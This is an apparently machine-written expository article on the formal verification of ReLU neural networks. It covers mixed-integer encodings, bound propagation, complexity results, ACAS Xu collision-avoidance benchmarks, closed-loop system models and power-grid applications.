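# When formal verification of a learned model fails: intractable equations and inadequate models of the physical system

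## What a verifier is asked and how it can fail to answer

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. It was first developed for conventional hardware and software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that Intel has used it to check chip designs, and that a revision of the aviation software standard DO-178C in the 2010s allowed formal proofs as evidence for flight software. Researchers have since applied it to learned models, which are functions whose parameters come from training on data instead of from a programmer. In practice, a learned model is usually a neural network. A network is a long list of numbers that an engineer can't interpret line by line like flight code, which makes a proof about it more desirable but also harder to get.

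An attempt at such a proof can fail because the mathematics is too hard to write down or too hard to finish. It can also succeed but be of little use, because the equations do not match how the real car, patient or aircraft behaves.

### The question and the three possible results

Most verification research concerns networks built from one simple activation function, the ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It passes positive values and replaces negative ones by zero. Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies the ReLU to every entry of the result. The last layer leaves the ReLU out:

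z₁ = W₁x + b₁,  h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂,  h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

… and so on, up to y = Wₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ

Once training has fixed the weights and biases, the network is an ordinary function y = f(x), and one can ask mathematical questions about it.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input in a given domain produces an output with a given property. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) defines the task this way. The domain is a bounded set of inputs, such as every image in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than some small amount ε. The property is a condition on the output, for example that the correct label gets the highest score. The verifier generally looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the domain whose output breaks the condition. It returns "verified" if it proves that no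 counterexample exists, "falsified" if it finds one, and "unknown" if it runs out of time or its estimates are too rough to decide. An "unknown" result means the property may be true or false.

The scoring rules of the field's annual competition treat a wrong result as much worse than a missing one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, 0 for a timeout or an unknown, and a penalty of 150 points for an incorrect result.

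Testing works differently. It runs the network on a finite number of inputs and checks each output. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. If the requirement is y ≤ 0.49, the network violates it only for x between 0.49 and 0.51. That is one hundredth of the domain, so a hundred inputs drawn at random all miss the violation about 37% of the time. If the requirement is y ≤ 0.6, every test passes, but no finite number of passed tests proves that the untested inputs meet the requirement. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

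A person can find the maximum of a network with two ReLUs by drawing its graph, but nobody can graph a network with thousands of ReLUs and hundreds of inputs, so a verifier has to work from equations.

### Turning a network into equations a solver accepts

Nearly all of a ReLU network consists of linear equations, z = Wh + b, and solvers can handle very large systems of these. The difficulty is the bend at zero in each ReLU.

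Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give an exact encoding of the bend. Let z be the input to one ReLU and h its output, and suppose that z lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l < 0 < u. Add a variable δ that may only be 0 or 1, and require:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·δ,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, then h ≤ 0 and h ≥ 0 give h = 0, and h ≥ z means z is zero or negative. If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then rules out negative z. So the four inequalities permit exactly the pairs (z, h) that a ReLU produces. Optimisation researchers call this a big-M encoding, after the letter M that usually stands for the large constant. Here l and u serve as the constants.

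An encoding rewrites the network and the property as equations and inequalities that a solver accepts. It combines the inequalities for every ReLU with the linear layers and the limits on the input, and the solver looks for the largest possible y. The resulting problem is linear except that some variables must be whole numbers, which makes it a mixed-integer linear program. Commercial solvers for such programs have existed for decades. Tjeng and colleagues require that every layer be piecewise linear, and that the property and the input domain be expressible as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

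The binary variables can make the problem slow to solve. Each can be 0 or 1, so k of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations, and the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Good bounds can remove many of these variables. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always passes its input through, and if u ≤ 0, it always gives zero. Such a ReLU is called "stable" and needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs largely because most of them were stable over the small input domains being checked. On one classifier of handwritten digits, with every pixel free to move by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. In another experiment, computing l and u for all possible images, instead of only those near the image being tested, raised the average time per image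 from 3.5 seconds to 58.

### One example by hand

The property for the two-ReLU network is y ≤ 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. A verifier can prove it by computing a guaranteed upper bound on y of 0.6 or less, or refute it by finding one input in that range with y above 0.6.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value at each step. The first ReLU receives x, between −1 and 1, so its output h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The second receives x − 0.5, between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. Combining the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂ gives an upper bound of 1.0 on y = h₁ − 2h₂. This bound is above 0.6, so there is no proof, but it is not a counterexample either, because h₁ = 1 needs x = 1 and h₂ = 0 needs x ≤ 0.5. The result is unknown because interval arithmetic does not track that both ReLUs depend on the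 same x.

A better method keeps some of that connection. Take the big-M inequalities and let δ be any number from 0 to 1. Eliminating δ leaves three conditions on each ReLU:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a plot of h against z they enclose a triangle. Two of its sides follow the true ReLU and the third is a straight line above it, joining the endpoints at z = l and z = u. This is a relaxation: a simpler set of constraints that contains every true behaviour of the network and some false ones, so that its bounds are safe but loose. For the first ReLU, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, the useful conditions are h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Together they give

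y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. This improves on 1.0 but is still above 0.6, so the result is again unknown. At x = 0.5 the relaxation allows h₁ = 0.75, whereas the real ReLU gives 0.5. A tool that reported this point as a violation without running the network on it would raise a false alarm.

Now split the domain at x = 0 and treat the halves separately. For x between −1 and 0 neither ReLU ever receives a positive number, so y = 0. For x between 0 and 1 the first ReLU is stable and h₁ = x exactly. The second is still uncertain, but the triangle's lower sides are all the calculation needs:

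y ≤ x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

The maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Both halves stay below 0.6, so the property is verified. The network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the bound is the true maximum.

This procedure, called branch and bound, splits a problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again any case the bound does not decide. Bunel and colleagues showed that several seemingly unrelated verifiers were versions of it that differed in how they split and how they bound. The two choices trade off, since looser bounds usually require more splits. Interval arithmetic can prove the same property, but if it halves the undecided piece each time, it needs six pieces where the triangle relaxation needs two.

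The example also shows the difference between soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false property. Interval arithmetic and the triangle are both sound here, since 1.0 and 0.75 are true, though loose, upper bounds. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides between verified and falsified. Neither method is complete alone, but adding branch and bound makes it complete. If the property had been y ≤ 0.4, the same split would have led to x = 0.5, where running the network would have refuted it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its queries.

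A verifier's algorithm can be sound while the program that implements it has bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample from one early-stage tool in the 2026 competition, 94 from the tool that came fourth, and 1 from the winner. Most verifiers also model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations.

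### Bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every case is slow on large networks, so the leading tools use a faster method that gives nearly the same bounds. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced this method as CROWN. CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines, then substitutes the lines through the layers until a single linear function of the input bounds the output. Maximizing a linear function over a box takes one pass of arithmetic.

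In the example, the line above the first ReLU is (x + 1)/2 as before. Below the second, any line α(x − 0.5) with a slope α from 0 to 1 is valid, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0 the bound is 1.0, no better than intervals. With α = 0.25 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75 for every x, which matches the triangle bound without a solver. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) added branch and bound. When a split fixes the sign of a ReLU's input, the method adds that fact to the bound as a term with an adjustable multiplier β, which again avoids solving a slow linear program. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes a later extension, GenBaB, that splits on other nonlinear functions, including the quadratic terms of power-flow equations. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition.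 Much of its speed comes from running all these operations in parallel on graphics processors.

### When no encoding exists

Some steps from input to output have no formula the solver can accept, contrary to what has been assumed so far. The sigmoid and tanh activation functions, for example, are smooth curves built from the exponential function, and no finite set of linear inequalities reproduces them exactly. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that an algorithm able to decide every verification question about networks with these functions exists if and only if arithmetic on the real numbers remains decidable when the exponential function is added. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether it does in the 1950s, and the question was still open when they wrote. The corresponding algorithm for ReLU networks exists,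 but it is slow.

The theorem limits verification in practice less than one might expect. CROWN bounds sigmoid and tanh between straight lines, just as it does ReLU, and proves many properties that way. But there is no guarantee that the process will end with a decision.

A component with no formula is a bigger problem. In one design that Giraud and colleagues study, the network's output goes to a numerical solver, which repeats a calculation until the numbers settle. Bound propagation has no fixed chain of operations to follow through that loop. The requirement can also lack a formula. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that, for models that generate text or images, it is hard even to identify and formalise the properties worth proving.

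### When the solver does not finish

In this kind of failure, the equations exist and are correct, but the verifier still returns "unknown". The proposer of one benchmark in the 2026 competition ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained with recent methods meant to make them provably robust. Each classifier was tested on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out, or about 5%. The rate was 14.3% for one enlarged network and under 1.5% for two others. These results can't be used to estimate the timeout rate for networks trained without verification in mind.

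Loose bounds are the usual cause, and they come from relaxing the ReLUs one at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that the triangle is the tightest possible relaxation of a single ReLU that uses only that ReLU's own input, yet in the worked example two triangles gave a bound of 0.75 when the true value was 0.5. Relaxing both ReLUs together would have given 0.5 at once, but computing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original problem. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) tested real classifiers and found that even the best layer-by-layer relaxation could not give tight bounds in the cases it examined. Later methods get tighter bounds than this by relaxing several inputs or several neurons jointly or by splitting, but they all need more computing time.

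### When the proof is about a different system

A network that steers a car is part of a closed loop. Its output turns the wheel, the car moves, and the sensors take a new reading, which becomes the network's next input. The requirement people care about, that the car stays on the road, concerns the car's position rather than the network.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of the loop as

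next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the state of the physical system, such as its position and speed, and u is the network. F describes how the system moves by itself, B how the network's output acts on it, ε is a disturbance from a permitted set, and δ is now the length of the time step. The system is safe if, from every permitted starting state, it avoids the unsafe states at each step and eventually reaches its goal. Only u comes from training. People choose the other parts, which make up the system model (the mathematical description of the machine, its sensors and its surroundings).

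*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The system property is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings, s and s′, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The property to be proved of the network alone is that its output differs from −2s + s′ by less than 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

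That condition does not mention the road or the wind, so applying it to the car requires substituting it into the equations of motion. The old position, the old velocity and the accumulated wind then cancel, and the car's next distance from the centre line is at most the sum of four terms: the latest wind shift (1), twice the current sensor error (0.5), the previous sensor error (0.25), and the network's deviation (less than 1.25). The total is below 3. A car within 3 units of the centre gives sensor readings within 3.25, which is the input domain of the network property, so the same argument applies at every later step.

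If the real wind shifts by 2, the same sum gives 4 and the readings can reach 4.25, where nobody has proved anything about the network. The verifier's result for the network and the deduction about the modelled car are both still correct, but neither applies to a car in that wind. Model checking, an older technique, exhaustively explores a simplified description of a system, and Urban and Miné similarly note that its guarantees hold for the description and not for the original system.

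Unlike the earlier failures, a wrong system model can't be detected from the verifier's output. When no encoding exists or the solver runs out of time, the people relying on the result can see that they have no proof, and they can shrink the input domain, retrain the network or go back to testing. When the system model is wrong, the verifier still returns "verified", just as it would if the model were right, and finding the error requires measuring the wind.

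## Aircraft collision avoidance: a small network and an exponential search

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS X is a newer alternative to TCAS, the system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS Xu takes readings about the aircraft that carries it (the "ownship") and another aircraft nearby (the "intruder"), and advises the ownship to turn or to stay on course. Since 2017, a set of small neural networks built for ACAS Xu has been a standard test case for verifiers. The properties of these networks are easy to write as equations, so the main obstacle to a proof is the size of the search.

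### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The original design was a lookup table. Engineers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem with uncertain information, then computed and stored the best advisory for each combination of sensor readings. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Researchers then trained networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

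Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, list the inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, also measured from the ownship's heading
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second
- τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

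The developers allowed nine values of τ and five previous advisories, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. That leaves each network with five inputs. Each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and five outputs, which are scores for "clear-of-conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

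Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the ownship, the answer must not be clear-of-conflict. In symbols, for every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,  v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960

the scores must satisfy

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

The angles are in radians, so the intruder is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and its heading is almost exactly opposite to the ownship's. A counterexample is an input in this range for which y_clear is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. These four inequalities are linear, so the whole query fits the big-M encoding.

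### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Earlier tools for this kind of proof could handle only very small networks, for example one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, while Reluplex could handle 300 neurons. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, and represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output h, which may not satisfy h = max(0, z) at first. The algorithm repeatedly moves any variable that is outside its bounds back inside, then picks a ReLU that violates this equation and corrects it. Often this leads to an answer without settling whether a particular ReLU is active (passing its input through) or inactive (giving zero). If the same ReLU needs correcting five times, Reluplex splits the problem into those two cases.

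Reluplex also tightens the bounds on the variables as it searches. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined the rest.

They first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Two of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved none of the queries, and the other two solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

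The ten ACAS Xu properties were much harder. The table below gives the 2017 results and those for the same networks in the 2026 verification competition.

| Property | Requirement | Katz and colleagues, 2017 | Time in 2017 | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the clear-of-conflict score is at most 1500 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | 45 proofs |
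| 2 | Same encounter: clear-of-conflict never has the worst score | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours | 2 proofs, 34 counterexamples |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not clear-of-conflict | 42 proofs | 8 hours | 42 proofs |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: not clear-of-conflict | 42 proofs | 3 hours | 42 proofs |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 proof | 5 hours | 1 proof |
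| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear-of-conflict | 1 proof | 50 hours | 1 proof |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | 1 counterexample |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear-of-conflict or weak left | 1 counterexample | 11 hours | 1 counterexample |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 proof | 28 hours | 1 proof |
| 10 | Distant intruder: clear-of-conflict | 1 proof | 6 hours | 1 proof |

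Reluplex decided 166 queries in about ten days of computing and ran out of time on five. Property 7 was difficult partly because its input domain covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle, and the full range of speeds.

The 35 counterexamples for property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The one counterexample for property 8 was a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this kind of disagreement, and the plan was to retrain the network.

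### The same queries in 2026

The 2026 competition tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The time limit was 116 seconds per query. Three tools decided every query, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. They were α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, and Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI write the code.

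On property 1, PyRAT took less than 3 seconds for each of the 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. On property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, Vibecheck needed 8.4 seconds and PyRAT 10.3. On property 7, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Five other tools also found one, but seven did not, including the tool that came fourth overall. Part of the speed-up since 2017 comes from hardware, because all three leading tools run on graphics processors.

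Ladner and colleagues identify the queries only by row number, so the property-by-property results here assume that the rows follow the order of the properties and networks. That order fits both the totals and the pattern of answers. If it is right, the results from 2017 and 2026 disagree once. Reluplex found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 of 36 networks, while at least five tools in 2026 proved the property for two of those 36. The 2017 result is more doubtful, because Katz and colleagues warned that their rounded arithmetic did not guarantee soundness.

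Most of the 47 counterexamples from 2026 are not alarming. Thirty-four are for property 2 on the 36 networks tested in 2017. Six are for properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those three networks apply when the previous advisory was clear-of-conflict and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation, and staying on course may well be right in that situation. Five are for property 2 on networks whose previous advisory was clear-of-conflict, and a bias towards repeating that advisory can't explain these five. The last two are for properties 7 and 8.

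Some ACAS Xu queries are hard for some tools. One set of 120 queries in the competition uses networks, some of them from ACAS Xu, that a program has rewritten to compute the same function with fewer stable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120, but PyRAT decided only 94, so the way a network is written can matter as well as the function it computes. In a newer set of 50 ACAS Xu queries, labelled "isomorphic", only α,β-CROWN decided all 50.

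### Why the worst case is hard

Each of the 300 ReLUs is either active or inactive, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear and a solver can answer the query quickly. Checking every pattern would work but take far too long. Probably no method is fast on every network, because such a method could also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most researchers believe is impossible.

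3-SAT is a classic problem in logic. A formula consists of clauses, each with three terms joined by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. An example is

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

Any such formula can be turned into a question about a ReLU network in five steps:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
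2. Compute "not x" as 1 − x, which is linear.
3. For a clause with terms p, q and r, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). If at least one term is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is 1. If all three are 0, the result is 0.
4. Add up the results for all the clauses. With m clauses, the formula is true exactly when the total is m.
5. Rule out inputs between 0 and 1, since three terms of ⅓ would also make a clause come out as 1. To do this, compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input x, with ε a small positive number, and require the result to equal ε. This happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

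In the example, setting all four variables to 0 gives clause results of 0, 1 and 1, which total 2, so the formula is false. Setting a, b and c to 1 gives a total of 3, so the formula is true. A verifier then tries to prove that no input meets the conditions in steps 4 and 5. Any counterexample is a solution to the formula, and a proof means that the formula has no solution. The network needs only one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so translating the formula into a network is quick.

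Katz and colleagues published this construction with a mistake in the last step. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, which is true of every x from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out problems with this step and repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also corrected the argument that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The original argument was to guess a counterexample and run the network on it, but nobody had shown that a counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern and solve the remaining linear program, from which the limit on the number of digits follows.

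They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for very simple networks. This holds for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. Choosing a simple architecture therefore gives no general protection against a slow search, although the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

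In practice, verifiers check very few of the possible patterns. Reluplex made about 3 million splits for its 166 decided queries, about 18,000 per query, and never needed anything close to 300 nested splits. This is partly because good bounds rule out many patterns at once, and partly because most patterns never occur for any input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the number of linear pieces in a network's function, which is roughly the number of neurons per layer raised to the power of the number of hidden layers times the number of inputs. For ACAS Xu that is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, which is far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ possible patterns but still far too many to check one by one.

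Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas are not always hard to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 of them, built from formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Half of the formulas had a solution. Four tools decided all 100 correctly. Three others found all 50 solutions, but each proved at most one of the other 50 formulas unsolvable. A tool can find a solution with one good guess, but it has to rule out every case to prove that none exists.

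### Few inputs do not make the problem easy

ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, while an image classifier has thousands. This might make verification manageable if the exponential part of the running time depended only on the number of inputs d. For a fixed d, the time would then grow only moderately with the size of the network. Computer scientists call a problem with this property fixed-parameter tractable. One example is checking whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs.

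Froese and colleagues showed that verification is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. They studied one of the simplest questions about a network, whether its output is positive for any input. Their proof starts from the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all connected to each other, which most researchers believe is not fixed-parameter tractable. They translate this problem into a question about a network with one hidden layer, in which the number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. A verification method that was fast for few inputs would therefore also solve the graph problem quickly for small k. Deeper networks are harder in this sense, and with no limit on depth the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

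All these results are for ReLU networks. Whether a complete algorithm exists for sigmoid and tanh networks depends on the open question that Isac and colleagues identified.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely, but it doesn't establish how slow the best algorithm must be. To estimate this, researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Froese and colleagues showed that if the hypothesis is true, checking the linear pieces of a network one by one is close to the fastest possible method.

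The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation by its AI. Anthropic published another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm without human input. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

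Verification of ReLU networks is still NP-complete, because that result depends only on translations between problems. Whether P equals NP also remains open. The lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including those of Froese and colleagues, no longer have a proof. They may still be true, but a method much faster than checking every linear piece may exist. The translation from the graph problem is still valid. The failure of the hypothesis removes one of the main reasons to believe that the graph problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, but does not by itself disprove it.

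This would not necessarily make a verifier faster. A running time of 2^o(n) describes only what happens as n grows without limit. An invented running time of 2^(100n/log₂n), for example, has this form but is smaller than 2ⁿ only when n exceeds 2¹⁰⁰. A verifier that used a fast 3-SAT algorithm would also have to turn a network into a formula, the reverse of the five steps above. The formula would have to describe the network's arithmetic digit by digit, with many more variables than the network has ReLUs, and this could cancel the gain in speed.

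### Stopping early and using fewer binary variables

More practical work has tried to shorten the search, which spends much of its time on queries that never finish. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, report that the verifier α,β-CROWN solved 918 of 929 queries in one benchmark using 1.5 hours of GPU time. In another, it solved only 193 of 500 and used almost 52 hours.

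The method predicts during a run whether the query will finish before the time limit. At regular intervals, a classifier makes this prediction using features of the query and of the search so far, such as the number of unstable ReLUs, the current bounds and the share of branches already proved. If it predicts a timeout with high enough confidence, the run stops and returns "unknown". This cut total running time by 64% on average, and the verifier still solved about as many queries. A wrong prediction can stop a run that would have found a proof, but it can't produce a false proof, so the verifier stays sound. The classifier must be trained on many completed runs, so the method is most useful for large batches of similar queries.

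Another approach is to encode the network with fewer than one binary variable per unstable ReLU. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, do this by writing the ReLU as

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2

If the solver is minimising an output in which |z| has a positive coefficient, we can replace |z| with a new variable t, where t ≥ z and t ≥ −z. Minimising pushes t down until it equals |z|, so the solver needs no binary variable. If the coefficient is negative, minimising pushes t up instead, and the solver needs a binary variable to keep t from exceeding |z|. The two-ReLU example in the previous section used the same fact for its second ReLU.

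This halves the number of binary variables in the last layer. In the middle layers, the ReLUs appear in the constraints, not in the quantity to be minimised, and Xu and colleagues prove that the same saving is impossible there unless P = NP. That proof does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation does not affect it. Their verifier gets around the limit by treating each middle layer in turn as if it were the last. This gives tighter bounds, which make more of the later ReLUs stable. They report timeout rates up to 40% lower than β-CROWN's and up to 53% lower than those of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Their verifier did not take part in the 2026 competition.

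### From the network to the aircraft

None of the ten properties refers to a collision. In property 3, the intruder is at most 1,800 feet away and the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same height, they meet in less than a second. Even if the ownship starts a strong turn immediately, it moves only about 22 feet to the side before then. The property is a sensible check on the network, but whether the aircraft collide depends mostly on the advice the network gave much earlier.

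Katz and colleagues were aware of this gap. They suggested combining their method with work by Jeannin and colleagues (2015), who had identified the positions from which the advice in an ACAS X lookup table prevents a collision.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the closed loop for the ACAS Xu networks directly. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see whether any permitted starting position could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory instantly and turns exactly as instructed, and an intruder that flies straight. When the proof failed, they made the cells smaller until they found collisions that also occurred with the original networks. The networks that had passed most of the checks in the table above could therefore still steer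 an aircraft into a collision, even under assumptions that all favoured the system.

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer study a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. They start with rules that specify which advice is safe in each state, and a proof that following these rules prevents a collision indefinitely. They then convert the rules into a property of the network and check it with a verifier. The rules contain products of variables, which standard tools can't handle, so their method breaks each query into linear pieces.

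They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time. For others, they listed every region of states in which the network's advice breaks the rules. In the flight model, the intruder again holds its course and the pilot follows the advice with at least a minimum acceleration. If the intruder turns towards the ownship or the pilot ignores the advice, the proof no longer applies.

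## Electricity grids: when the physics makes the equations too hard to solve

The ten ACAS Xu properties refer only to the network's inputs and outputs. For an electricity grid, the requirement often concerns something the network does not output, such as the current in a transmission line. A verifier can check such a requirement only if the query also includes the grid's equations. These equations are well established, but they multiply unknown quantities by each other, which a mixed-integer linear program does not allow.

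### Why operators want a network

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest safe way to run a grid. The operator knows the demand at each point and has to choose each generator's output so that supply matches demand and every generator, line and voltage stays within its limits. Engineers call the points where lines, generators and loads connect "buses", and they usually measure a grid's size by its number of buses.

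Operators solve this problem for electricity markets, daily operation and planning. Wind and solar power make supply harder to predict, so operators now want to solve the problem more often and for many possible situations. A neural network trained on solved examples can compute an approximate solution directly from the demands. In tests by Giraud and colleagues on grids of 57 to 793 buses, one type of neural network was between 6,780 and 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver, and its solutions had generation costs within about 4% of the optimum.

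A neural network that is accurate on average could still overload a line for some rare combination of demands. The goal is to prove that no combination of demands in a given range breaks a limit. If some combination does, the next best thing is a proof that no limit is exceeded by more than a known amount.

### Linear physics keeps the problem solvable

The simplest model of a grid is known as "DC" optimal power flow. Despite the name, it describes an alternating-current grid, but it assumes that the voltage has the same fixed magnitude everywhere. The power P in a line then depends only on the voltage angles θ₁ and θ₂ at its two ends, which measure how far one bus's wave runs ahead of another's:

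P = (θ₁ − θ₂)/x

Here x is the line's reactance, a fixed property of the line. Because all these equations are linear, one can eliminate the angles and write each line flow as a weighted sum of generation minus demand at every bus. If H holds the weights, d the demands, f(d) the generation that the network chooses and F the line's limit, then

overload = |H·(f(d) − d)| − F

The only nonlinear parts are the network's ReLUs and the absolute value, which needs one more binary variable. Finding the worst overload over all permitted demands is therefore a mixed-integer linear program, and the big-M encoding works as before.

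Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, solved this program for seven grids of 9 to 300 buses. Their networks had three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and every load could vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On a laptop, computing the bounds for the ReLUs took 3.4 minutes on average, and finding the worst violations took another 1.4 minutes. The table compares these violations with the worst ones among the 100,000 solved examples used for training and testing. Figures are in megawatts, averaged over five networks per grid.

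| Grid | Generator limits: worst in the data | Generator limits: worst by optimisation | Line limits: worst in the data | Line limits: worst by optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
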